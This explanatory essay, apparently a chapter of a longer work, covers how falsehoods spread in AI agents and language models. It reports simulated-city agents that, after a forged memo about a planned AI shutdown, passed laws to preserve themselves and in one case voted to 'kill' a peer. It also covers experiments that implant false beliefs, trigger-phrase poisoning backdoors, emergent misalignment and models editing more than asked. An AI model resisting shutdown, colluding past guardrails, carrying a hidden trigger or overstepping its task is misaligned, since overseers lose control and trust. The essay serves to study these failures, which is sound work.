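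Correction helped more than general precautions. Refuting the specific claim and having the platform issue corrections worked best. In the best result that Yu and colleagues highlight, acceptance fell from 84.4% to 27.8%. No measure removed the false belief completely. A claim about an invented product is hard to refute by searching, because few web pages record that a product does not exist.

### A false memo in simulated cities

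The honest agents in that network had only one claim to judge. In an experiment that the company Emergence AI published in September 2026, a falsehood reached agents while they were running simulated cities. Angelo (2026) reports in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* that the experiment had eight simulations, each with ten agents that worked, voted and kept memories. *Emergence World* (2026), the company's earlier paper on the platform, explains that such long runs are meant to show whether a compromise spreads and how the population detects it and recovers.

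Inc. Russia gives the fullest account of the memo. Seven of the eight cities used a single model each, and the other mixed several. Most ran for 16 days, but one had collapsed by the fourth. On the tenth day, the researchers showed all the remaining agents a memo, forged in the name of the city's administrator, saying that humans were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world.

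All the agents received the memo at once, so the episode is better evidence about checking and correction than about how a falsehood spreads from agent to agent. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* reports that some agents in every affected city acted or published before verifying the memo, and could then pass it on as true. The agents also accepted false information from one another without checking it. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes a case in which this ended in a vote to "kill" another agent.

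Inc. Russia describes how three of the cities responded to the memo:

| Model running the city | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Passed a law to preserve their legacy within 78 minutes, then several constitutional amendments over the next five days, one of which abolished the central bank |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | Checked the memo and published a refutation after 2 hours and 45 minutes |
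| Claude Opus 4.8 | Published a refutation after two days |

The DeepSeek agents corrected the error without help, but the false version kept circulating afterward. By the time the Claude agents published their correction, agents in the city had already discussed the invented threat at length. A constitutional amendment is even harder to undo, because it stays in force after its supporters learn that the memo was forged. In these cities, repealing one took the votes of 70% of the living agents.

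Emergence AI ran each city only once, so the differences may be due to chance as much as to the models. The company also designed the environment to expose weaknesses. The results show that a group can act on a false memo for hours or days before correcting it, but not how often this would happen.

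## False facts trained into a language model

The forged memo reached the agents as text, but a falsehood can also be in a model's weights. Researchers put false facts there to study how they affect the model. Knowledge editing changes a small part of the weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, in this case on thousands of documents written as if the false fact were true. With either method, the model may learn to repeat the falsehood without changing its answers about anything that follows from it.

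### If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome

Suppose a model learns that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. If it applied this consistently, some of its other answers would change and others would stay the same:

| Question | Answer before | Answer if the tower is in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is the tower in? | France | Italy |
| Which city should a visitor fly to? | Paris | Rome |
| Where is the "Iron Lady" (the tower's nickname)? | Paris | Rome |
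| Is the Louvre or the Colosseum closer to it? | The Louvre | The Colosseum |
| Which currency buys a ticket? | The euro | The euro |
| How tall is the tower? | 330 metres | 330 metres |
| Where is the Louvre? | Paris | Paris |

Questions about the tower's history are harder to answer. Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower for the 1889 world's fair in Paris. If it stands in Rome, the fair may have taken place there, or somebody may have moved the tower afterwards. The false fact is consistent with both, so there is no single right answer about how the tower came to be in Rome.

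*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "ripple effect" for the further changes that an edit implies. The effect can be small or very large. For example, an edit that moves Rome to France also implies changes to the Colosseum's country and the language people speak around it.

### Changing one stored fact

Many editing methods treat a layer of the network as a lookup table. The layer receives a list of numbers k, which might represent "Eiffel Tower", and multiplies it by a table of weights W to produce an output v, which leads the model towards "Paris". To get an output v* that leads to "Rome", the simplest edit adds a correction to W:

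new W = W + (v* − v) · kᵀ / (k · k)

With input k, the layer now produces v*. With any other input j, the output moves by

(v* − v) · (k · j) / (k · k).

The last fraction measures how much j overlaps with k. If it is 0, the output for j doesn't change. If it is 0.3, the output for j moves by 30% of the full correction. Methods used in practice refine this formula to protect other facts.

An edit like this spreads more strongly to things the model represents similarly, whether or not they follow from the edited fact. The model may represent the Louvre much like the Eiffel Tower, so an edit that moves the tower to another city may wrongly move the Louvre too. It may represent "the landmark built for the 1889 world's fair" very differently from "the Eiffel Tower", so it may still place that landmark in Paris even though the edit implies a new location. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating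 Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations.

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods, MEND, ROME (an acronym unrelated to the city) and MEMIT. They used 2,000 facts that had recently entered the database Wikidata, and 2,000 invented changes to older facts, half of them about popular subjects. They counted only edits that worked and questions that the model could answer beforehand. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with an Eiffel Tower example for each type of question.

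| Type of question | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows by a logical rule (the tower's country) | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Combines the edit with a fact about the new answer (the mayor of the tower's city) | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Reaches the edited subject through another one (the city of Eiffel's best-known tower) | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Should not change (the tower's height) | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

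Average scores for the models with edited weights ranged from 38% to 66%. The models did well when a question used another name for the same subject, scoring at least 86.8%. Facts about popular subjects, which would include the Eiffel Tower, were especially hard to change consistently. On the logical questions, ROME scored 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects in the model GPT-J, but 5.5% for popular ones, which are connected to many more facts.

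When an edit failed to spread to related facts, it often still disrupted the model's old answers about them. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model. The model kept its old answer in 20.5% of them, gave no real answer in 45% (writing something like "unknown"), and named something wrong or produced unrelated text in the rest.

Writing the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than any of the three methods. On LLaMA it beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average. So the model could often infer the consequences of a premise in the prompt, but changing the stored fact did not produce the same consequences.

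These models are now several generations old. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer editing method, AlphaEdit, on Llama 3.3 70B, a model ten times the size of the LLaMA above. AlphaEdit did poorly on all the tests, often changing one aspect of a false story but not the rest. Adding more reworded versions of each edit brought no consistent gain. The tests were demanding because AlphaEdit replaces one short answer with another, and these falsehoods were stories several paragraphs long. Researchers are still working on the problem, for example in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

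### Training on documents that assume the falsehood

Slocum and colleagues had more success with synthetic document fine-tuning. They first described a world in which the false fact is true, which settles questions like the one about the 1889 fair. They then had a language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages, and fine-tuned Llama on these and ordinary web text. They did this for 24 false facts, one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

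To test whether the false fact spread, they gave the model tasks that depended on it but didn't ask about it. The model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery's kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false world or the true one, and they excluded responses that didn't clearly fit either. The fine-tuned models used most of the false facts in all three kinds of task. A model trained on a false law of gravity also changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

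To test whether the trained beliefs would withstand challenge, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Most of the trained beliefs persisted, while models that had only read the false fact in a prompt often stopped asserting it.

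In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, a thinking model, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning also didn't consistently bring the model back to the truth. In one answer, the model wrote that 350°F was the common advice and still chose 450°F. Thinking had protected models against a history of wrong sums, but the correct numbers were in the context in that case. Here the model had to check the false fact against weights that contained it.

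Slocum and colleagues looked for internal evidence with a probe, a simple classifier whose input is a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They trained the probe to separate true statements from false ones on other subjects, then applied it to the implanted facts. It classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. This test is weak on its own because it gave similar results for falsehoods that the model had only read in a prompt and later abandoned.

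They therefore built a stricter probe using a smaller model, in which they had implanted 20 false and 20 true facts. This time they trained the probe to detect implanted falsehoods, and tested it on subjects it hadn't seen. It caught most of them, but missed three of the five false events dated before the model's original training data ended, and all of those dated after. The model doesn't necessarily disbelieve the falsehoods that the probe detects, because the probe may be responding to some quirk of the synthetic documents, which used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages.

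### Why plausible falsehoods lasted longer

The false events, such as a golfer turning down a new league, took hold best, while claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance, took hold worst. The model trained on the gravity claim used it to solve physics problems but labelled it false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer predicted about 60% of the variation in success between facts on most measures. A likely reason is that a false event contradicts few other things the model has learned. A false law of gravity conflicts with what the model has learned about planetary orbits, tides and many worked problems, and the new documents can't change all of that. When the model evaluates the false law, those other facts provide evidence against it, much as correct loop closures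 can outweigh a false one in a well-connected map.

Slocum and colleagues also tested the variety of the documents, keeping the number at 40,000 but changing how many different instructions they came from. Close paraphrases of one text were enough to make the model state the false fact when asked directly, but it used the fact in indirect reasoning much more often after training on documents that presented it in many different settings. It made no clear difference whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none.

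In a follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to get the same result without training a new model for every falsehood. They fine-tuned one 8-billion-parameter model on documents about roughly a thousand facts, with the relevant fact in a marked field before each document. They then put new false facts in that field. Except when a fact concerned events after the model's training data ended, the model reasoned about the consequences of a new fact nearly as often as a model trained on that fact alone. But the models trained on a single fact maintained it more consistently when a question assumed the truth or the user objected.

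### How many documents it takes

In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, a model typically began to favour a false fact after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the least plausible facts needed the most. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 250 documents were needed for a different kind of training.

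"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on text that included a small number of harmful documents. These documents were meant to make the models write gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If success had depended on that share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

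Language models learn by minimising the logarithmic loss, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose 1,000 documents complete the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in", 999 of them with "Paris" and one with "Rome". The best prediction gives "Rome" a probability of 0.1%, and adding more documents that say "Paris" lowers it further. But if a trigger phrase appears only in the harmful documents, gibberish always follows it, however much clean text there is. The model then needs only enough examples to learn the pattern. This simple account fits the result, but it leaves out a lot, including the order of the documents and the greater ability of large models to learn from few examples.

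The 250 documents taught the models a response to a rare phrase, not a belief that spread. The response implies nothing about Paris, gravity or baking, and without the phrase the models wrote normally. In related experiments, a trigger phrase made a model switch from English to German, and similar-looking phrases rarely had the same effect. An attacker wants the effect to be this narrow, because a change that affected other answers would be easier to notice.

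Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch, at a rate that varied between runs. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such triggers survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so the figure of 250 does not measure how many documents would compromise a finished product.

Ordinary facts do face competition from true text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of four Qwen2.5 models on texts about 52 well-known facts, varying the share of texts that gave a false version. When 10% were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% it was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it was over 55%. (The paper's abstract gives the 55% figure for any share from 50% up, which its detailed results don't support.)

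Models often kept the right answer through a long stretch of training, then switched to the false one within a short stretch. When asked to explain a false answer, models at an early stage made up coherent reasons, such as that helium has four protons. After more training, they kept the false answer, but their explanations broke down into repetition.

The models also gave the false answers when questions were asked in new ways. The effect carried over only partly to Russian, where the models became less accurate but more of their answers were unclear instead of matching the false version. Churina and colleagues restored up to 56.8% of the changed beliefs by copying activations from the model as it was before the false training. This shows where in the network the change had its effect, but only someone who still has the old model can use it as a repair.

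The training text contained only these 52 facts, and the largest model had 7 billion parameters. A real update would mix any falsehood with much other material, so the percentages don't predict what would happen if 10% of the web were wrong about something.

### Side effects that don't follow logically

Training on falsehoods can also change answers that have no logical connection to them. In the experiments by Churina and colleagues, it sharply lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, while continued training without the false versions lowered them only modestly. But the 7-billion-parameter model improved on a test of formal logic, so the damage was not general.

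Sutradhar and Roger measured another side effect by asking models whether various things were real, including real entities, famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts, and names invented for the test, such as the Ondari River. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, although their scores on general tests of knowledge, science and mathematics hardly changed. This may be because the synthetic documents present many invented details as real.

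In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The models then sometimes gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class.

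The code was insecure in both cases, so the difference must come from what the examples implied about the assistant. One explanation resembles the earlier example of the careless writer. An assistant that secretly gives people dangerous code is probably malicious, and a model that learns to write like a malicious assistant may do so on other subjects too.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, with some questions getting much worse answers than others. A model's activations on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how bad its answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also changed the activations for the training examples and unrelated questions in similar ways, which suggests that one internal change affected both.

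Emergent misalignment shows that the logical implications of training data do not reliably predict how far its effects will spread. A model trained on insecure code may change its behaviour in conversations that never mention code. This is not a ripple effect, because insecure code implies nothing about what advice to give on other subjects, and the training examples need not contain a false statement. Effects can also spread less than logic would suggest, as when a model edited to place a tower in Rome fails to conclude that the tower is in Italy.

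### A single false example

None of these experiments trained a model on just one false document, but they suggest that one document is unlikely to give a model a lasting belief that contradicts well-known facts. A hundred documents weren't enough to teach a response to a trigger phrase, even though no other text contradicted it. A false claim about the Eiffel Tower would also have to compete with all the true ones. A single edit can change an answer immediately, but somebody has to make it deliberately, and the change often doesn't carry over to related facts.

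The risk is higher for an obscure subject. If only three documents mention a small company and one gives the wrong founder, a third of the evidence is wrong instead of a thousandth. Recent events are similar, and falsehoods about them were among the easiest to implant.

Repetition also raises the risk. Websites may copy a false article hundreds of times, or developers may train on the same small collection repeatedly. Slocum and colleagues found that for plausible facts, repeated training on fewer documents worked about as well as one pass through many. A mistaken note from one agent's run would therefore probably have little effect if developers added it once to a large training set, but the model could learn the mistake as fact if they added notes from hundreds of agents that had all made it.

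## Where the comparison with corrupted data holds and where it fails

Data corruption usually means that a stored value has changed since someone saved it, for example because a disk is failing. One flipped bit can turn 10 into 1,034. Training notes can contain a false statement without being corrupted in this sense.

To detect such changes, software stores a checksum, a short number calculated from the data. Suppose a school's file lists the ages of five children as 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, and stores their sum, 50. If one of the 10s later becomes 1,000, the new sum of 1,040 doesn't match the stored one, so the software replaces the damaged file with a clean copy. A plain sum misses changes that cancel out, as when the 9 and the 11 both become 10, so real systems use more complex formulas. With a common 32-bit checksum, random damage has about a one in four billion chance of going unnoticed.

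False beliefs differ from damaged files, which can be detected mechanically and repaired exactly. The comparison with corrupted data works better for how a bad value affects a calculation.

### One bad value in a calculation

The mean of the correct ages is 10. Replacing one 10 with 1,000 raises the mean to 208, although the other four entries are still right. The median, the middle value when the numbers are in order, stays at 10.

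Statisticians measure this kind of resistance with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data you would have to replace to move the result as far as you liked. For the mean, it is one in five with five numbers and one in a million with a million numbers, because one extreme enough value can do this. For the median of five numbers, it is three in five. Replacing two of the ages with 1,000 can't push the median above 11, but replacing three makes it 1,000. In large datasets, the median's breakdown point is close to one half.

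A single false loop closure shrank the least-squares map from 10 metres to under one because least squares, like the mean, can be badly distorted by one bad value. An estimator with a high breakdown point, such as the median, resists bad values only if the system has several measurements of the same thing. The A330's captain typed in only one starting longitude, so taking a median would have left the error in place.

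How much a wrong number distorts a mean also depends on how far off it is. Changing one 10 to 11 in a set of five numbers moves the mean by only 0.2. A false belief such as "Alex has received my question" isn't extreme, but it was enough to waste a whole run.

### Documents that change with each edit

Language models can also corrupt files in nearly the ordinary sense. Laban, Schnabel and Neville tested this at Microsoft in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026). They used DELEGATE-52, a set of editing tasks on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, cooking and crystallography.

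Every task comes with an instruction that reverses it. For example, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would end with the original ledger. Laban and colleagues chained ten round trips, or 20 edits, and compared the document with the original after each round trip. Every edit was a new session, so an earlier mistake could reach a later edit only through the document.

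The comparison is based on meaning, not wording. In a recipe, rewriting 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it sharply. The table shows five of the 19 models. A "large loss" is a drop of at least 10 percentage points in one round trip.

| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with at least one large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
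| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 72% |

The first three models, the strongest in the test, lost about 25% on average, and all 19 together lost about half. The averages fell smoothly, but individual documents didn't degrade steadily. Large losses made up between 81% and 97% of the damage, depending on the model, and many round trips did almost no harm. Short tests also predicted the results of long ones poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

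The losses did not accelerate, although Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding. After ten round trips, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved more than the roughly 72% it would have kept if every trip had lost the same share of the remaining content as the first. In longer runs of 100 edits, the damage slowed but didn't stop, and GPT-5.4 ended with less than 60% of the content preserved. Old damage seems to stay in the document while new damage is added, but the experiment didn't separate the two by planting a single error and following it.

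GPT-5.4 did worse with more text. After 20 edits, it had preserved about 91% of 1,000-token documents and 60% of 10,000-token documents. Its context normally included documents on the same topic that the edits didn't need, and removing them raised its average from 71.5% to 77.8%. Giving it tools for running code and writing files lowered the average to 68.3%.

A checksum can't detect a wrong edit, because correct edits change it too. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a count of the entries might reveal. The strongest models mostly left entries in place but introduced errors into them. A user who keeps every version can restore a clean one, but has to notice the error first and loses the good edits made since that version.

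Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* cautions that DELEGATE-52 is a stress test with little human checking, and that its tools were simpler than those in commercial products. Strong models lost less than 1% on average when editing Python code. Newer models have replaced the ones in the table, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

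Models still tend to change more than necessary. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) describes a test in which models had to fix a bug that a small, known change would have removed. Many strong models fixed it but also rewrote other code, for example by adding input checks or rearranging calculations. These extra changes are not necessarily errors, but a reviewer has to read them all to find out.

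### Intact and false

A checksum can show whether data has changed since it was recorded, but not whether it was correct to begin with. If a school secretary enters a 10-year-old's age as 11, the software calculates the checksum from the 11. Later checks will pass as long as the entry stays the same, and every backup made from it will also contain the 11.

Wang and colleagues also argue that an integrity check can confirm that an agent's stored memory is unchanged, but whether the memory is true depends on where it came from and what it means. They therefore include a record of each fact's origin among the safeguards that could have caught errors in the failed runs they studied.

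People can find some false entries without any checksum. A teacher who sees an age of 1,000 will reject it because no child is that old. Such a plausibility check works on intact files but misses believable mistakes, which only an independent source can expose:

| Entry for a child aged 10 | Checksum | Plausibility check | Birth certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, after disk damage | Caught | Caught | Caught |
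| 11, after disk damage | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| 1,000, typed by mistake | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| 11, typed by mistake | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The last row describes the usual situation with a false belief. The certificate could also be wrong, but it would probably not contain the same typing mistake.

### Whether one lie needs others

Damage to one entry in a file leaves the other entries unchanged, whereas a reasoner draws conclusions from its beliefs, so one false belief can produce others. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), an essay on honesty, argues that facts are so connected that one lie can require several more. In his example, someone falsely claims to have been on a business trip. When asked what the trip was about, the liar invents confidential talks with a major client. The listener is impressed and offers to thank the liar's boss,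 so the liar has to say that the boss is out of the office.

Yudkowsky accepts that many lies never get out of hand. Whether they do can depend on m, the average number of further lies that each lie makes necessary. If m is below 1, the expected total is 1/(1 − m), which is two lies for m = 0.5 and ten for m = 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite.

The essay doesn't establish how large m usually is. A reader commented that people rarely check what others tell them, which would make m small. One of Yudkowsky's own examples also failed. In *Dark Side Epistemology*, a companion essay, he suggests that a geologist could recognise a driveway pebble if somebody claimed to have found it on a beach, but he adds that a geologist told him otherwise, since most driveway pebbles come from beaches.

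*Dark Side Epistemology* also argues that the most harmful falsehood is one that somebody wants to protect. A false belief need not do lasting damage if the person drops it on discovering the mistake. But somebody determined to keep it may have to deny the facts that contradict it, then the general laws behind those facts, and finally the rules of reasoning. Yudkowsky imagines a man who believes there is a dragon in his garage. When asked for evidence, the man replies that beliefs about dragons don't need any. He could use the same excuse to protect many other false beliefs, so it may do him more harm than his belief in the dragon.

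These arguments rest on examples of people with a motive to deceive others or themselves. The vending-machine agent added one false explanation after another without any obvious motive of that kind.

### Beliefs that never meet

A falsehood can spread only if the reasoner connects it with other beliefs. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, in *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021), review evidence from psychology and argue that people often don't make these connections. In their view, the mind stores information in separate fragments and normally updates one at a time, rather than holding all beliefs in a single web where every change affects the whole. A contradiction prompts a revision when both beliefs are in the same fragment, but it may not when they are in different ones.

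The philosopher David Lewis reported having believed that a street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs are compatible, so he could use them in pairs as long as he never considered all three together.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum also propose that the mind can store the same belief in several fragments, so correcting one copy leaves the others unchanged. They cite conditioning experiments in which a dog learns in one room that a bell means food, then hears the bell without food in another room until it stops salivating. Back in the first room, it salivates at the bell again. In some studies, learned responses returned even after 160 trials of such unlearning. A conditioned response may not be a belief, so whether these findings extend to human beliefs is open to dispute.

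Extra copies of data in a storage system let software restore the true value after damage. If Bendaña and Mandelbaum are right, though, extra copies of a false belief in a fragmented mind can bring it back after a correction. They expect the beliefs with the most copies to be the hardest to change, and suggest that people's flattering beliefs about themselves are among these.

Fragmentation is compatible with much of what Yudkowsky argues, because he writes mainly about connections between facts, while fragmentation concerns connections between stored beliefs. A lie about a business trip may conflict with a dozen other facts and still survive if nobody considers those facts together. Poor connections between beliefs also limit how far a falsehood spreads, as with the edited language models that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome but often not in Italy.

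### Withdrawing a belief and what rests on it

Correcting one age from 1,000 to 10 fixes the school's file, but not a report that already gives the mean age as 208. Similarly, correcting a reasoner's false belief does not by itself correct the conclusions already drawn from it. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that records the reasons for each belief so that it can later withdraw conclusions that have lost their support. Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, explains how such programs work.

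Suppose an investigator wants to know whether anybody was in a shop at 9 pm:

- A: A customer remembers buying milk there at 9 pm.
- B: The shop was open at 9 pm.
- C: Somebody was in the building at 9 pm.
- D: The door log shows that a cleaner was inside from 8 pm to 10 pm.

A supports B, and B supports C. D also supports C independently. The program labels every belief "in" or "out". If the customer realises that she was thinking of another day, the program marks A out and follows the links forward. B had no other support, so the program marks it out too. C stays in because D still supports it.

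| Belief | Its support | After withdrawing A | After also withdrawing D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The customer's statement | Out | Out |
| B | A | Out | Out |
| C | B, or D | In | Out |
| D | The door log | In | Out |

If the investigator deleted only A, as one would replace a bad value in a file, they would still believe that the shop was open. Deleting everything inferred from A would also remove C, even though the door log supports it. Full retraction means withdrawing a belief along with the conclusions that rest only on it, which requires a record of what supports each conclusion.

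A careless version of this procedure can fail when beliefs support each other. Suppose the investigator has also inferred that a cashier was on duty because the shop was open, and counts the cashier's presence as a further reason to think the shop was open. After A is out, each belief still appears to have support, but only from the other. A later kind of program avoids this by storing the original assumptions each belief depends on. Both beliefs would depend on A alone, so both would go out.

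Recording reasons also saves work. Suppose a program has added 100 assumptions, and the next one reveals a contradiction caused by the 37th. If the program undoes them in reverse order, it must withdraw 64 assumptions before the contradiction disappears, then restore 63 of them. With recorded reasons, it can go straight to the few assumptions that produced the contradiction.

The recorded reasons narrow down which beliefs could be false, but they don't identify which one is. If the cleaner insists that she was at home at 9 pm, either she or the door log may be wrong, or somebody else may have used her badge. One program that Shapiro describes has its user choose which belief to give up. Philosophers and logicians have proposed giving up as little information as possible, but this rule can preserve a false belief. If a false assumption supports twenty conclusions and the true assumption that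 contradicts it supports only one, following the rule means keeping the false one. In 1998, Shapiro knew of no working system that applied this rule automatically.

Language models don't come with such a record. A claim in the context may appear without any reason for it, and the weights contain no list of which answers depend on which training documents. Wang and colleagues point out that actions add a further difficulty, because an agent restored to an earlier state may repeat a payment it has already made. Ordinary software can recognise a repeated request by its label, but an agent's model writes the request again and may word it differently, so the label may not match.

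### Corrections that people remember but don't use

People often keep relying on a false claim even when they remember its correction. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert tested this in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), using a story about a warehouse fire. Participants read that a closet near where the fire started contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and later read that this was wrong and the closet had been empty. Many still referred to the paint and gas when answering questions about the fire, such as what might have caused the explosions, although most could recall the correction.

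Participants relied less on the paint and gas when the story also provided another cause, such as evidence of arson. In terms of the shop example, the correction removed A but left people with a conclusion they still needed, that something had caused the explosions. They could give up A more easily when they had a D that supported that conclusion.

Later studies found the effect again. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang reported in 2010 that warning people about the effect in advance reduced it but did not remove it. Saoirse Connor Desai and Stian Reimers repeated the basic procedure online in 2019, including in a preregistered study with 323 people, and found the effect with both open and multiple-choice questions. But the average effect may be small. A 2020 meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky, covering 6,527 people, found that the influence remaining after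 a correction was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.05. Corrections worked less well if people had seen the misinformation repeatedly or if the correction came later.

Continued influence isn't always a mistake. A reader may reasonably wonder whether the second message about the closet is more reliable than the first, and someone who gives it an 80% chance of being right should still consider the paint and gas. Connor Desai, Toby Pilditch and Jens Madsen made a similar argument in 2020. The comparison with corrupted data fails here because someone replacing a damaged file with a verified copy doesn't have to judge which version to trust.

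### Noticing a conflict

Repairing a damaged file requires spare information stored for the purpose, but a reasoner can sometimes detect a falsehood just by considering its beliefs together. For example, sketching Lewis's street and railway on one sheet of paper shows that his three beliefs can't all be true. He would still need a map or a compass to find out which of them is wrong.

A model that rechecks its answers without new evidence may not improve them. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports a test in which two OpenAI models answered a set of questions and then revised their own answers. Average accuracy over five runs fell from 96.8% to 96.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 84.2% to 83.1% for GPT-5.2. Both drops are small, and GPT-5-mini's is within the usual variation between runs, but neither model improved. Revision can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, whereas comparing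 a checksum again never alters the file.

New evidence can also fail to correct a false belief. Agents in failed runs usually didn't use contrary evidence, and a reasoner that uses it may explain it away. For example, a program that trusts the school's file completely could conclude that the entry of 1,000 is an age in weeks, which would make the pupil 19. It would then have a second false belief, that the class includes an adult, and might order a larger desk. Changing the entry back to 10 removes the reason for the second belief, but the program will keep that belief and the order unless it recorded the reasons for them.
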